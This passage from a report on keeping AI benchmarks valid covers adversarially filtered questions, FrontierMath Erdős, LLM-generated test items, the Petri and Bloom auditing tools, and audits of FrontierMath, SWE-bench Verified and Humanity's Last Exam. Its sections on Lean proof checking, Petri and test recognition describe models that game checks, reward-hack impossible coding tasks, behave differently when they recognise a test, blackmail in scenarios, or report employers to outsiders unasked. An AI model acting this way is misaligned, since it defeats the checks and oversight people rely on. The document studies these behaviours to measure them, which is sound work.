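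The proposed remedy is to arrange the loops in a hierarchy. People look for questions that several models combined get wrong, and these questions feed into further loops. In the example, the three models together fail on at most 0.11% of questions, so the awkward kind of question would make up at least 4.5% of their combined failures instead of 0.5%. A model that got all questions of this kind wrong would then exceed its error allowance. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved that a hierarchy guarantees more progress than a single chain of rounds, but it needs many more models and much more data collection.

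The theorem shows that a stall is possible, not that it is likely. It also concerns models that train on the collected failures, so it doesn't directly apply to a private test that developers never see. Evaluators can still learn from it that people who look for the newest model's mistakes may seldom find the rare ones that all models make.

A more practical problem is that the questions are biased against whichever model the writers were trying to defeat. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a large pool of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated. If the evaluator keeps only the questions that the first model got wrong, the first model scores 0% on them and the second scores about 80%, although the two are equally good. Real models share many weaknesses, so the second model's score would also fall, but usually by less. The drop would probably be larger for a close relative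 of the first model than for a model from another company.

Humanity's Last Exam, the set of expert questions, used such a filter. Contributors could submit a question only after showing that leading models failed it. Phan and colleagues (2025), who built the test, acknowledged that this partly explained the low scores at its launch. Those models still got a few questions right on the finished test because their answers vary between attempts. The filter also explains some of the difference in scores between the models used for filtering and later ones.

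The easiest protection is to leave the models used to select questions out of the ranking. An evaluator can also use several unrelated models to select questions, or include questions that people chose without consulting any model and report those scores separately. These unfiltered questions also show how often a model fails at ordinary work, which a score of 30% on a collection of known failures does not.

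### Questions nobody has answered

An unsolved problem has no answer key that could leak or contain errors. Errors in answer keys led Epoch AI to correct many problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1-4. With an unsolved problem, however, the evaluator needs some way to recognise a correct answer that nobody has seen before.

One way is to choose open problems whose solution is an object that a computer can check, such as a graph with certain properties. Epoch AI's earlier collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, does this. Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that most open problems ask for a general proof and don't fit this format. Each problem also needs its own checking program, and Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs didn't recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in the collection have no solution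 of the required kind.

FrontierMath Erdős, which Epoch AI released on 1 September 2026, asks for proofs instead. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August. He required each to be one whose solution could be published in a high-level journal. The selection was personal, and seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, a favourite subject of his. One new idea about Sidon sets could conceivably settle all seven.

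The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step. A model could cheat by proving a similar but easier statement, or by changing a definition so that the conjecture becomes trivial. The checker therefore compares the submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture and its definitions, allows only Lean's standard axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again in a separate container.

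Someone still has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the original problem. Fifty of the 68 statements came from a library that Google DeepMind maintains. Epoch AI used AI to write the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder for reasons that have little to do with mathematical ideas. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model had settled earlier. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it relied on a deep result that was missing from Lean's library. A model could therefore find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes formalising it.

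Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The model has no internet access, but it can use mathematical software and an offline collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. In the first results, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Four other models solved none: OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

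A difference of two problems could easily be luck when each model has a single try. Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra that don't count towards its score, some with larger budgets or a different set-up. Astra solved five problems across all the attempts, including the official ones.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
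| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved both of its officially counted problems every time, so those successes were evidently not flukes. The other three show how much the score depends on the budget. Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in a set of n must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this during the official run, but Epoch AI had calculated its spending using another model's prices. At Astra's actual prices, the disproof cost $405, which was over the limit, so Epoch AI didn't count it. With a $500 limit, the score would have been three out of 68.

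With the extra attempts, Epoch AI's runs with Astra cost more than $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

A controlled test is still worth having when AI companies announce their own solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom note that such announcements tend to leave out details such as failed attempts, cost and the amount of human help. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had given its model. This success rate of about 9% can't be compared with Astra's 3% because the problems, model and budget were all different.

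### When somebody solves a problem outside the test

The October release, announced in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), also settled many of the FrontierMath Erdős problems at once. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October. That count includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a score for any model.

A solution from outside doesn't change the scores of models that have already taken the test, or affect a new model whose training data ended before the solution appeared. On 29 October, the latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch AI had tested was June 2026, before any of the 17 solutions. For models with later cutoffs, Epoch AI can leave out the problems solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

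This deals with leaked answers but makes the comparison less fair. For a model with a cutoff after October, 51 problems would remain. Both of Astra's official successes would be among the 17 removed, so its score would drop from two out of 68 to zero out of 51. Astra and the other systems failed to solve the remaining problems, so they would be at the same disadvantage as a model used to select questions. Epoch AI could avoid some of this unfairness by publishing scores on both the full list and the unsolved problems. A new model's failure on a solved problem is still informative, since having the answer in its training data should only have helped.

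Problems that drop out are also hard to replace. Obscure conjectures are plentiful. Another benchmark, OEIS Open, has 492 about sequences of whole numbers, though Adamczewski and Bloom consider their mathematical significance uncertain. Important problems are scarcer, and AI systems are now solving them quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counts dozens of open problems that AI solved, or gave a lot of help in solving, within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November.

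The First Proof project avoids some of these difficulties by using research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so the organisers know that each problem has a solution and roughly how long it is. First Proof (2026) reported the results of the third round on 14 October. It used ten problems with solutions of at most 12 pages. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, at a total cost of $36, and the best system, which ran Astra inside a more elaborate harness, solved nine. Thirty experts spent two days grading the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical prose. First Proof then published the problems and solutions, so it needs a new set for every round.

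### Choosing between the sources

| | Newly published material | Questions written to defeat a model | Unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Low per question if a program makes them, but the work never ends | High, because people must write and check every question | Little writing, but about $20,000 to test one model on FrontierMath Erdős |
| Control over difficulty | Weak, since it depends on what people publish | Good for the model the writers faced, uncertain for others | Very weak, since nobody knows how hard a problem is until it is solved |
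| Range of subjects | Wide, wherever the source also supplies an answer | Widest, since people can write about anything they can check | Narrow, and so far mostly mathematics |
| Resistance to contamination | Good until models train on the new material | Good until the questions are published or leak | Best at first, but a published solution ends it for that problem |

For most purposes, new publications are the sensible place to start, because they cost the least and an evaluator can publish each set of questions after using it. The money saved on writing questions is best spent on updating the test on schedule, since a "live" test that nobody has updated for a year is effectively a fixed test.

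Paying people to write questions makes more sense when no publication supplies suitable tasks, or when the purpose is to find a model's weaknesses. It is a poor way to rank models unless the evaluator leaves the models used to select the questions out of the ranking. Unsolved problems can show whether a model can do something new, but they are much less useful for comparing ordinary models, since four of the first five models tested on FrontierMath Erdős scored zero.

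## Can language models write the new test cases?

Language models can write test questions much faster than people can, but someone still has to check them. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,854 multiple-choice problems generated from five textbooks for $515. Two experts spent 118 hours checking fewer than 300 of them.

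Test cases need more checking when the model writing them has more freedom. Inventing a whole conversation leaves much more room for mistakes than changing the numbers in an existing problem.

### Changing an existing item

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18 a day. The most cautious way to renew this problem is to turn it into a template. If the ducks lay e eggs and Janet eats b, bakes with m and charges p dollars an egg, the answer is (e − b − m) × p. A program can then pick new numbers and calculate the answer, provided that e is larger than b + m. Templates stop a model from relying on a memorised answer, but a model trained on this kind of problem will do well on every version.

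*Benchmark Self-Evolving* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4 more freedom and had it rewrite test items in six ways. The table applies them to the question about Janet's eggs.

| Change | New version | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | The same facts in different sentences | $18, unchanged |
| Irrelevant detail | Janet also has cows, and keeps their milk for herself | $18, unchanged |
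| Numbers | 20 eggs, of which she eats five and bakes with four, at $2.50 each | $27.50 |
| Different question | What does she earn in a week if she uses two more eggs a day for an omelette? | $98 |
| Added step | How many days does she need to save $100? | 6 days |
| Question about the method | Which steps lead to the answer? | A description of the two steps |

The answer key stays the same only if the change affects nothing the answer depends on, and this is easy to get wrong. If the text left out the fact that Janet keeps the milk, she might be selling it at the market too, and $18 might be wrong. With the added step, $100 divided by $18 is 5.56, so the key is correct only if Janet counts whole days.

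GPT-4 also checked the items. It first discarded any original item that it couldn't answer. After it wrote a new version of an item and its answer key, it checked the key in a separate step, then wrote a wrong answer and checked that this answer failed. Only items that passed both checks went into the test.

On the GSM8K items, ChatGPT's score fell from 93.33% to 60.83% when the question changed or gained a step, and from 91.29% to 79.25% when only the background text changed. The larger drop is weak evidence of memorisation because questions with extra steps are harder anyway. GPT-4's score fell from 100% to 85% on the new questions, but it couldn't have risen because GPT-4 had already removed every original item it got wrong. Some scores rose, such as Llama 2's, which went from 36.14% to 47.59% on the new questions in a logic test.

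### Working out the solution first

A language model that writes a question and then solves it can make a mistake in either step. DARG, a 2024 method by Zhang, Chen and Yang, reduces this risk by changing the solution before the text. It represents a question as a graph, with the given numbers as points and the calculations as connections between them. In Janet's case, a subtraction leads to 9 eggs and a multiplication to $18. If the evaluator adds a daily feed cost of $3 to the graph, the answer becomes $15. A language model then writes the new question from the graph, and a model that can run code solves that question to check whether the result matches the answer from the graph.

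This second check matters because a question can still be badly worded. For example, "Feed costs $3" could mean $3 a day or $3 per duck. The method also needs tasks that can be represented as a graph, so it suits arithmetic better than, say, judging the tone of a letter.

Islam and colleagues use a similar idea to write new problems from textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads a chapter, builds a chain of steps that each apply something from it, and writes a question that requires those steps. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, checks each step and sends faulty problems back for repair. Checking a written solution is easier than solving the problem, so the second model can approve some problems that it might have got wrong on its own.

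### Using several models to choose the replacement

*ARENABENCHER* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) argues that small changes to numbers or wording seldom work outside one type of task. Its method lets a language model write a new question, as long as the question tests the same ability as the old one.

1. GPT-4o describes the ability that an item tests, such as multi-step arithmetic with distances.
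2. It writes five possible replacements, each with an answer.
3. It checks that each answer is correct and that the question still tests that ability.
4. Three models, drawn from a pool of six, try the surviving questions. The questions that cause them the most trouble become examples for the next round of writing.
5. After three rounds, the hardest question replaces the original.

Using three models is meant to avoid questions that exploit one model's quirks. The updated tests were harder. The table gives the accuracy of all six models on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning.

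| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, updated | CommonsenseQA, original | CommonsenseQA, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, instruction-tuned | 90.1 | 58.6 | 68.6 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 87.8 | 52.1 | 53.0 | 26.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, instruction-tuned | 78.3 | 38.1 | 65.1 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 26.4 | 60.6 | 32.0 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 52.2 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.4 | 12.9 | 42.1 | 22.3 |

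Liu and colleagues also say the method preserves comparability, but these results don't support that claim. On GSM8K, Mistral-7B went from 21.9 points behind Llama-3.2-3B to 13 points ahead. On CommonsenseQA, the instruction-tuned Llama went from 3.5 points behind the leader to 19.1 points ahead of that model. The new rankings might be better if some models had memorised the original items, but nobody could place an old score and a new score on the same scale.

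The paper's abstract also describes updates that are fair and separate the models better, but raising one of these measures lowers the other. Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy. Fairness is 100 minus the average distance between each model's failure rate and the mean failure rate. Since a failure rate is 100 minus an accuracy, these distances are identical, and the two measures always add up to 100. With three feedback models, separability fell from 15.2 to 12.2 on GSM8K, from 8.5 to 7.2 on CommonsenseQA and from 17.1 to 14.5 on a set of harmful requests.

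Three annotators reviewed 100 of the new GSM8K questions and judged 96 correct and 95 faithful to the original purpose. One faulty question asked for a comparison of speed and distance without giving a time, so nobody could solve it. Choosing the hardest candidate makes such mistakes more likely to remain, because every model fails a question with no valid answer. Still, a 4% error rate is far too small to explain drops of 30 points.

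### Searching for one model's failures

*Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation* (Brown, Balehannina and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model, the evaluator, to write new questions for another particular model, the target. Statistical methods can also fit a test to a model, but they do so by selecting items from an existing pool.

The target first takes an ordinary test. The evaluator then receives some questions that the target got right and some that it got wrong, often with the target's reasoning, and proposes an explanation of the target's weakness. For a legal test, the explanation might be that the target loses track of long clauses with several exceptions. The evaluator writes a question to test this explanation, then uses the target's answer to refine the next question.

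A third model rejected 40% to 70% of the proposed questions, depending on the subject, for faults such as a wrong answer or insufficient difficulty. Another filter removed a further 20% to 50% for being too similar to earlier ones. The researchers tried the method with six datasets:

- LegalBench, on the interpretation of contracts and other legal texts
- a test of consistency in forecasts
- TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions
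- HarmBench, on requests that a model should refuse
- a new set of 300 invented people, used to test whether a model would write harassing messages about them
- a test of politeness in English, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese

The forecasting test doesn't require anyone to wait for the outcome. Suppose a model gives event A a 50% chance, and B a 40% chance if A happens. It should then give a 20% chance to both happening. With a = P(A), b = P(B given A) and c = P(A and B), the inconsistency score is

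v = |ab − c| / √[ab(a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)) + c(1 − c) + β],

where β is a constant that keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero. A model that answered 30% instead of 20% would score about 0.18 if β were negligible. Questions from the search produced inconsistency scores about twice as high as the original questions did.

A model's results also depend on which model writes the questions. GPT-4o's inconsistency score was 0.33 when Llama 3.1 70B wrote them and 0.62 when DeepSeek-R1 did. Questions that were hard for a strong model were usually hard for weaker ones too, but o1-mini was an exception. The forecasting questions aimed at it were relatively easy for other models, perhaps because it is a weak forecaster.

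When an evaluator searches for questions that a model gets wrong, the failure rate it finds can't be read as the failure rate in ordinary use. The same is true of questions that people write to defeat a model. If a model fails on 1% of ordinary questions, an evaluator that tries 100 unrelated ones has a 63% chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). A search that learns from earlier answers should need fewer attempts.

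To estimate the ordinary rate, an evaluator needs to know how often people ask the kind of question the search uncovered. If contracts with several exceptions make up 2% of a law firm's requests, and the model gets half of a random sample of them wrong, these contracts add one percentage point to its overall failure rate. The search can show that these contracts are a problem, but the 2% has to come from the firm's records.

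### Turning a described behaviour into a score

Some tests have no answer key because they measure a tendency, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In late 2025, Anthropic released two open-source tools that generate such tests. Petri tests for many kinds of bad behaviour, while Bloom measures one kind in detail.

A researcher using Petri writes a seed instruction, a short description of a scenario. For example, the tested model might be in charge of email security at an invented company and learn something it could use for blackmail. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the results whenever the tested model uses a tool. The auditor can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript on qualities such as deception.

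Anthropic first ran 111 seeds on 14 models. In some scenarios, models reported their employer to outsiders for harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic suggests that the models may have been following a familiar story rather than trying to prevent harm. A score alone wouldn't have shown this, so someone has to read the transcripts.

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts with a description of one behaviour, such as delusional sycophancy, in which a model encourages a user's false beliefs instead of questioning them.

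1. A model reads the description, with any sample conversations, and explains what would count as the behaviour.
2. It invents scenarios, such as a user who believes that they can communicate with their pet by telepathy.
3. It plays the user for up to a set number of turns, five in this case, and adapts to the tested model's replies.
4. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10. The main result is the share of conversations with a score of at least 7.

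The researchers tested 16 models in this way on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour. To check the scores, they rated 40 conversations by hand and compared their ratings with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75. Both had an advantage because the researchers had improved the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

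A rank correlation also doesn't show whether a judge is always two points too harsh, an error that would push many conversations past the threshold of 7. The researchers therefore compared low, medium and high scores separately, and found that agreement was best for the low and high ones.

In another check, Bloom's developers instructed models to behave oddly, for example by becoming more and more cheerful, and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as often.

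Some outside evidence also supports Petri. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) describes a trial in which Petri's general "concerning" score almost perfectly separated ordinary models from versions whose safety training had been removed. These differences are large, so the trial shows only that the tools can detect obvious misbehaviour, which is easier than ranking two models that both behave well most of the time.

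Small choices in the set-up can change the results greatly. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to measure reward hacking, here meaning that a coding model cheats on an impossible task instead of admitting that it can't do it. For one pair of auditor and tested model, giving the auditor transcripts of the tested model's work on a related benchmark raised the average score from 1.7 to 6.1 on a scale of 1 to 10. Most of the effect remained when the auditor received only the benchmark's abstract, so the description of how to provoke cheating probably mattered more than the transcripts. For another pair, giving the auditor a real codebase to imitate lowered the score from 4.8 to 1.3.

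The tested models were the same throughout, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a model cheats in absolute terms. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) similarly explains that absolute scores depend on how many of the scenarios could provoke the behaviour. A comparison is more meaningful if every model faces the same auditor, judge and settings, but the ranking can still change. Gupta and colleagues studied how much Claude models favour themselves when judging, and found that rankings shifted considerably with the amount of reasoning they allowed the evaluator, although Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased.

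### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. A model that realises it is being tested may behave better than usual, so a low score for bad behaviour could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4 repeatedly mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed Sonnet 4.5's conversations that were unrealistic, invalid or showed that it recognised a test, its measured bias towards itself rose slightly.

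Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, was designed to make the scenarios more believable. A classifier checks each of the auditor's messages and sends back any that seem unrealistic for a rewrite. Anthropic also revised the old seeds by hand, adding details such as specific names and places, and wrote 70 new ones. With the classifier and the revised seeds together, the rate at which Claude models voiced suspicion fell by a median of 47.3%.

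As a side effect, some models didn't detect the opportunities for misbehaviour, which the researchers had hidden among more ordinary material. This was part of the reason scores for taking drastic action without being asked then fell. Anyone comparing two versions of such a test needs to check how many models detected the opportunity in each version.

In May 2026, Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, along with a third version that incorporates Bloom, hoping that independence from any AI company would make the results more credible. An add-on described in Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* runs the tested model inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, with its usual instructions and tools. The auditor still simulates most of the tool results, but no longer has to simulate the software around them.

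A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore show the tested model one transcript from a test and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. A model that couldn't tell them apart would pick the test transcript about half the time. The researchers treat the result as closer to an upper limit on recognition, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one while working.

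They tried Dish on coding scenarios, and a second method, critique refinement, on a broader set. In critique refinement, the auditor drafts four versions of each message, and a copy of the tested model criticises them and picks the most realistic. The table shows how often the models judged the test transcript more realistic.

| Tested model | Broad set, standard Petri | Broad set, critique refinement | Coding, standard Petri | Coding, Dish |
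|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |

Both methods help, but every figure is still far below 50%, and Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 can nearly always identify the test.

More realistic scenarios also provoke different behaviour. With critique refinement, the "concerning" score rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score came from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator after finding blatant wrongdoing when no responsible person was available. The realistic versions rarely create that situation and more often place a harmful request within routine work. Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with such a request than with an openly harmful one.

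Some scenarios also drifted from what the researchers wanted to test, particularly for GPT-5.5, which mentioned the original purpose in only 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. Evaluators should therefore score how closely a conversation follows its seed, as Ahlqvist and colleagues did, before they interpret a change in behaviour.

### Checking what the generator wrote

Wrong answer keys are the easiest problem to measure. Islam and colleagues had experts independently solve a random tenth of their textbook problems. The experts found three wrong keys among 100 machine-learning problems and none among 80 corporate finance and 22 personal finance problems. They also checked problems that at least one of the two strongest models had missed, where wrong keys should be more common, and found two wrong keys among 88.

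These are good results, but finding no errors in a sample of 22 is still compatible with an error rate of 10%. A question can also be ambiguous even if its answer key is correct. One of Brown and colleagues' generated questions asks about the shape of a falling raindrop and includes both "like a hamburger bun" and "different shapes" among its answer options. Large drops flatten into a bun shape and small ones are nearly round, so a knowledgeable person could defend either answer.

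Generated questions can also be too similar. The usual safeguard is to convert each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then remove questions whose numbers are too close. This catches repeated topics and phrasing but can miss two differently worded problems that need the same reasoning. Islam and colleagues also spread their questions almost evenly across textbook chapters, although this can't reveal topics that the books leave out. In Bloom, a setting controls how many scenarios are new and how many are variations. A set of 50 conversations can contain only ten distinct scenarios plus four variations of each, which justifies much less statistical confidence than 50 separate scenarios would.

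A generator's blind spots are harder to find because none of its test cases cover them. Wang and colleagues' method is limited by design because it discards every original item that GPT-4 can't answer. In Bloom, the results also depend on which model plays the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the model instructed to become more cheerful scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about six points when other models played the user. Evaluators can use generators from several companies and ask people to contribute scenarios, as Petri's makers do. Models from different companies may still share a blind spot, so failures reported by real users are also a valuable source of test cases.

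Finally, a model may have an advantage on questions that it wrote or approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and checked Islam and colleagues' problems, and both were among the 12 models tested. If Opus 4.6 misunderstood a topic, it could have approved a wrong answer key and later received credit for agreeing with it. The expert check limits how often this could have happened but doesn't measure the advantage. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving GPT-4o out of their comparison, and Slater and colleagues chose judges from companies that had made neither the auditors nor the tested models.

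When an evaluator can't exclude the model that wrote the questions, the best check is to have another company's model write a second set to the same specification. If each of the two models does better on its own set than on the other's, relative to the remaining models, the evaluator should leave both out of the ranking. If neither does, the two may still share an advantage over the remaining models, which only questions from people or another source could reveal.

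## How are faulty questions and answer keys found and corrected?

Questions written by experts need the same checks as generated ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI announced that it had addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1-4, a test that mathematicians wrote and vetted.

### The FrontierMath audit

Earlier corrections gave little indication of how widespread the errors were. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records fixes to two of the 48 private Tier 4 problems in January 2026, one for a faulty grader and the other for a wording mistake. Epoch AI also corrected the wording of a public problem from the easier tiers. Several models had answered 281718171540, which was correct for the problem as written, but the answer key was for the problem its author had meant to ask.

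Two of 48 problems is about 4%. The counts Epoch AI published with the second version on 12 June are about ten times higher.

| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share corrected or removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1-3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

The AI-assisted review that Epoch AI announced in May had flagged about a third of the problems, or roughly 117. The human check should have lowered that count, but 147 problems were changed, so at least 30 of them were probably not on the May list. Some of these may have had lesser faults, since the May figure covered only fatal ones.

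Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's guide to the new version of FrontierMath, reports that Epoch AI described the errors as small but critical. A small error can ruin a FrontierMath problem because the model must give an exact answer and gets no partial credit. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were in the private set, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 60% on the first version.

Models scored higher on the corrected test, but their ranking stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's digest of Epoch AI's posts. GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 reportedly rose from about 35% to about 73%. These scores correspond to about 17 of the 48 private problems before the revision and about 30 of the 41 after it.

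Removing bad problems explains little of that rise. Even if GPT-5.5 had failed all seven removed problems, removing them would have raised its score only to 41%, with 17 correct answers. The other 13 correct answers must come from corrected problems or from differences between the two runs. Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so at least one of the 13 probably came from a difference between runs, unless the reported scores were rounded enough to explain the extra answer.

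Unless the runs differed a lot, GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the 12 corrected problems but only about 60% of the 29 that Epoch AI left unchanged. This is probably because an AI-assisted review finds errors most easily in problems that AI can solve. If so, the hardest problems could still have wrong answer keys, because no model solved them well enough to reveal the errors.

A later result makes this less of a worry. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems. A model is unlikely to match a wrong key by accident when the answer is a long number, so few wrong keys can remain unless Astra made the same mistakes as the AI used in the review. By then, however, the repaired test could measure little further progress.

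### Tests that reject working code

In coding benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of automated tests. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a bug and runs hidden tests on its fix. To create the benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and kept 500.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the cause of the slow progress. It chose the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The audit revealed serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

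| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task never mentions |
| Tests check for work that the task doesn't request | 18.8% | The original fix dealt with three bugs, but the task describes only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

These percentages correspond to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, although the news site The Decoder reported the 59.4% as a share of the whole benchmark. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, which is 2.7 percentage points above the 80.9% that models had already reached.

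A model can still pass a faulty task if it remembers the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, based on the Django software, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Above a certain score, further gains on the benchmark may therefore mostly reflect memory.

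In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Even if it had repaired the tests, models would still have seen the solutions. It recommended using SWE-bench Pro until better tests were ready. OpenAI had found some contamination in that benchmark too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

The audit also shows the limits of repeated expert review. If each reviewer had a 60% chance of noticing a fault, independently of the others, three reviewers would miss about 6% of faults and six would miss 0.4%. In practice, reviewers often miss the same faults, because they all read the same description and may overlook the same alternative solution. A capable model's failed attempts can supply the solutions they overlooked.

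### From Humanity's Last Exam to HLE-Diamond

Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and this filter increases the share of wrong answer keys. If 5% of submitted questions had a wrong key, and models failed all of these but only 20% of the sound questions, then 50 faulty and 190 sound questions out of 1,000 submissions would pass the filter. The share of questions with a wrong key would rise from 5% to 21%.

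The research organisation FutureHouse checked the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, using outside experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed work directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The 30% is not an exact error rate, because published papers can also be wrong. But The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

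In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to repair the whole exam. Experts and models first checked each question and its answer, and passed only 668 of the 2,500. The researchers then repaired and certified another 1,143, leaving 689 neither verified nor repaired. OpenTrain, a site that summarises research papers, quotes their finding that eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version.

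The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have also revised it. In an earlier round, Scale AI used models with web search to look for questions whose answers were easy to find online. People checked these questions, removed those that were too easy to look up, and replaced some of them with questions held in reserve.

HLE-Diamond is the more thorough revision. Its makers cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The set has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and 272 of them include an image. Artificial Analysis previously tested models on the 2,158 text-only questions of the full exam, and it warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

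Dropping 1,500 questions removes errors but also changes the mix of subjects and difficulty. Artificial Analysis made a similar revision to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, when it corrected faulty questions, discarded ones that were too easy and added new ones in the same update. After such an update, overall scores alone don't show how much of a change comes from better answer keys. An evaluator could find out by scoring models on the retained questions twice, first with the old wording and keys and then with the new ones.

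### Finding suspicious questions from models' answers

Experts can't carefully review every question in a test as large as MMLU, which has about 14,000. Evaluators therefore use models' answers to decide which questions people should check first.

The simplest way to find errors is to look for questions on which the strongest models disagree with the answer key. Disagreement is stronger evidence of an error when the models all give the same alternative answer, as several did on the misworded FrontierMath problem, because wrong answers to a sound but very hard question are more likely to vary. Strong models can still share a misconception, particularly when there are only four options.

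Weaker models' answers provide more information. The table shows an invented example with six models, ordered by their score on the rest of the test. The last column gives the correlation between that score and success on the question.

| Score on the rest of the test | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | Correlation |
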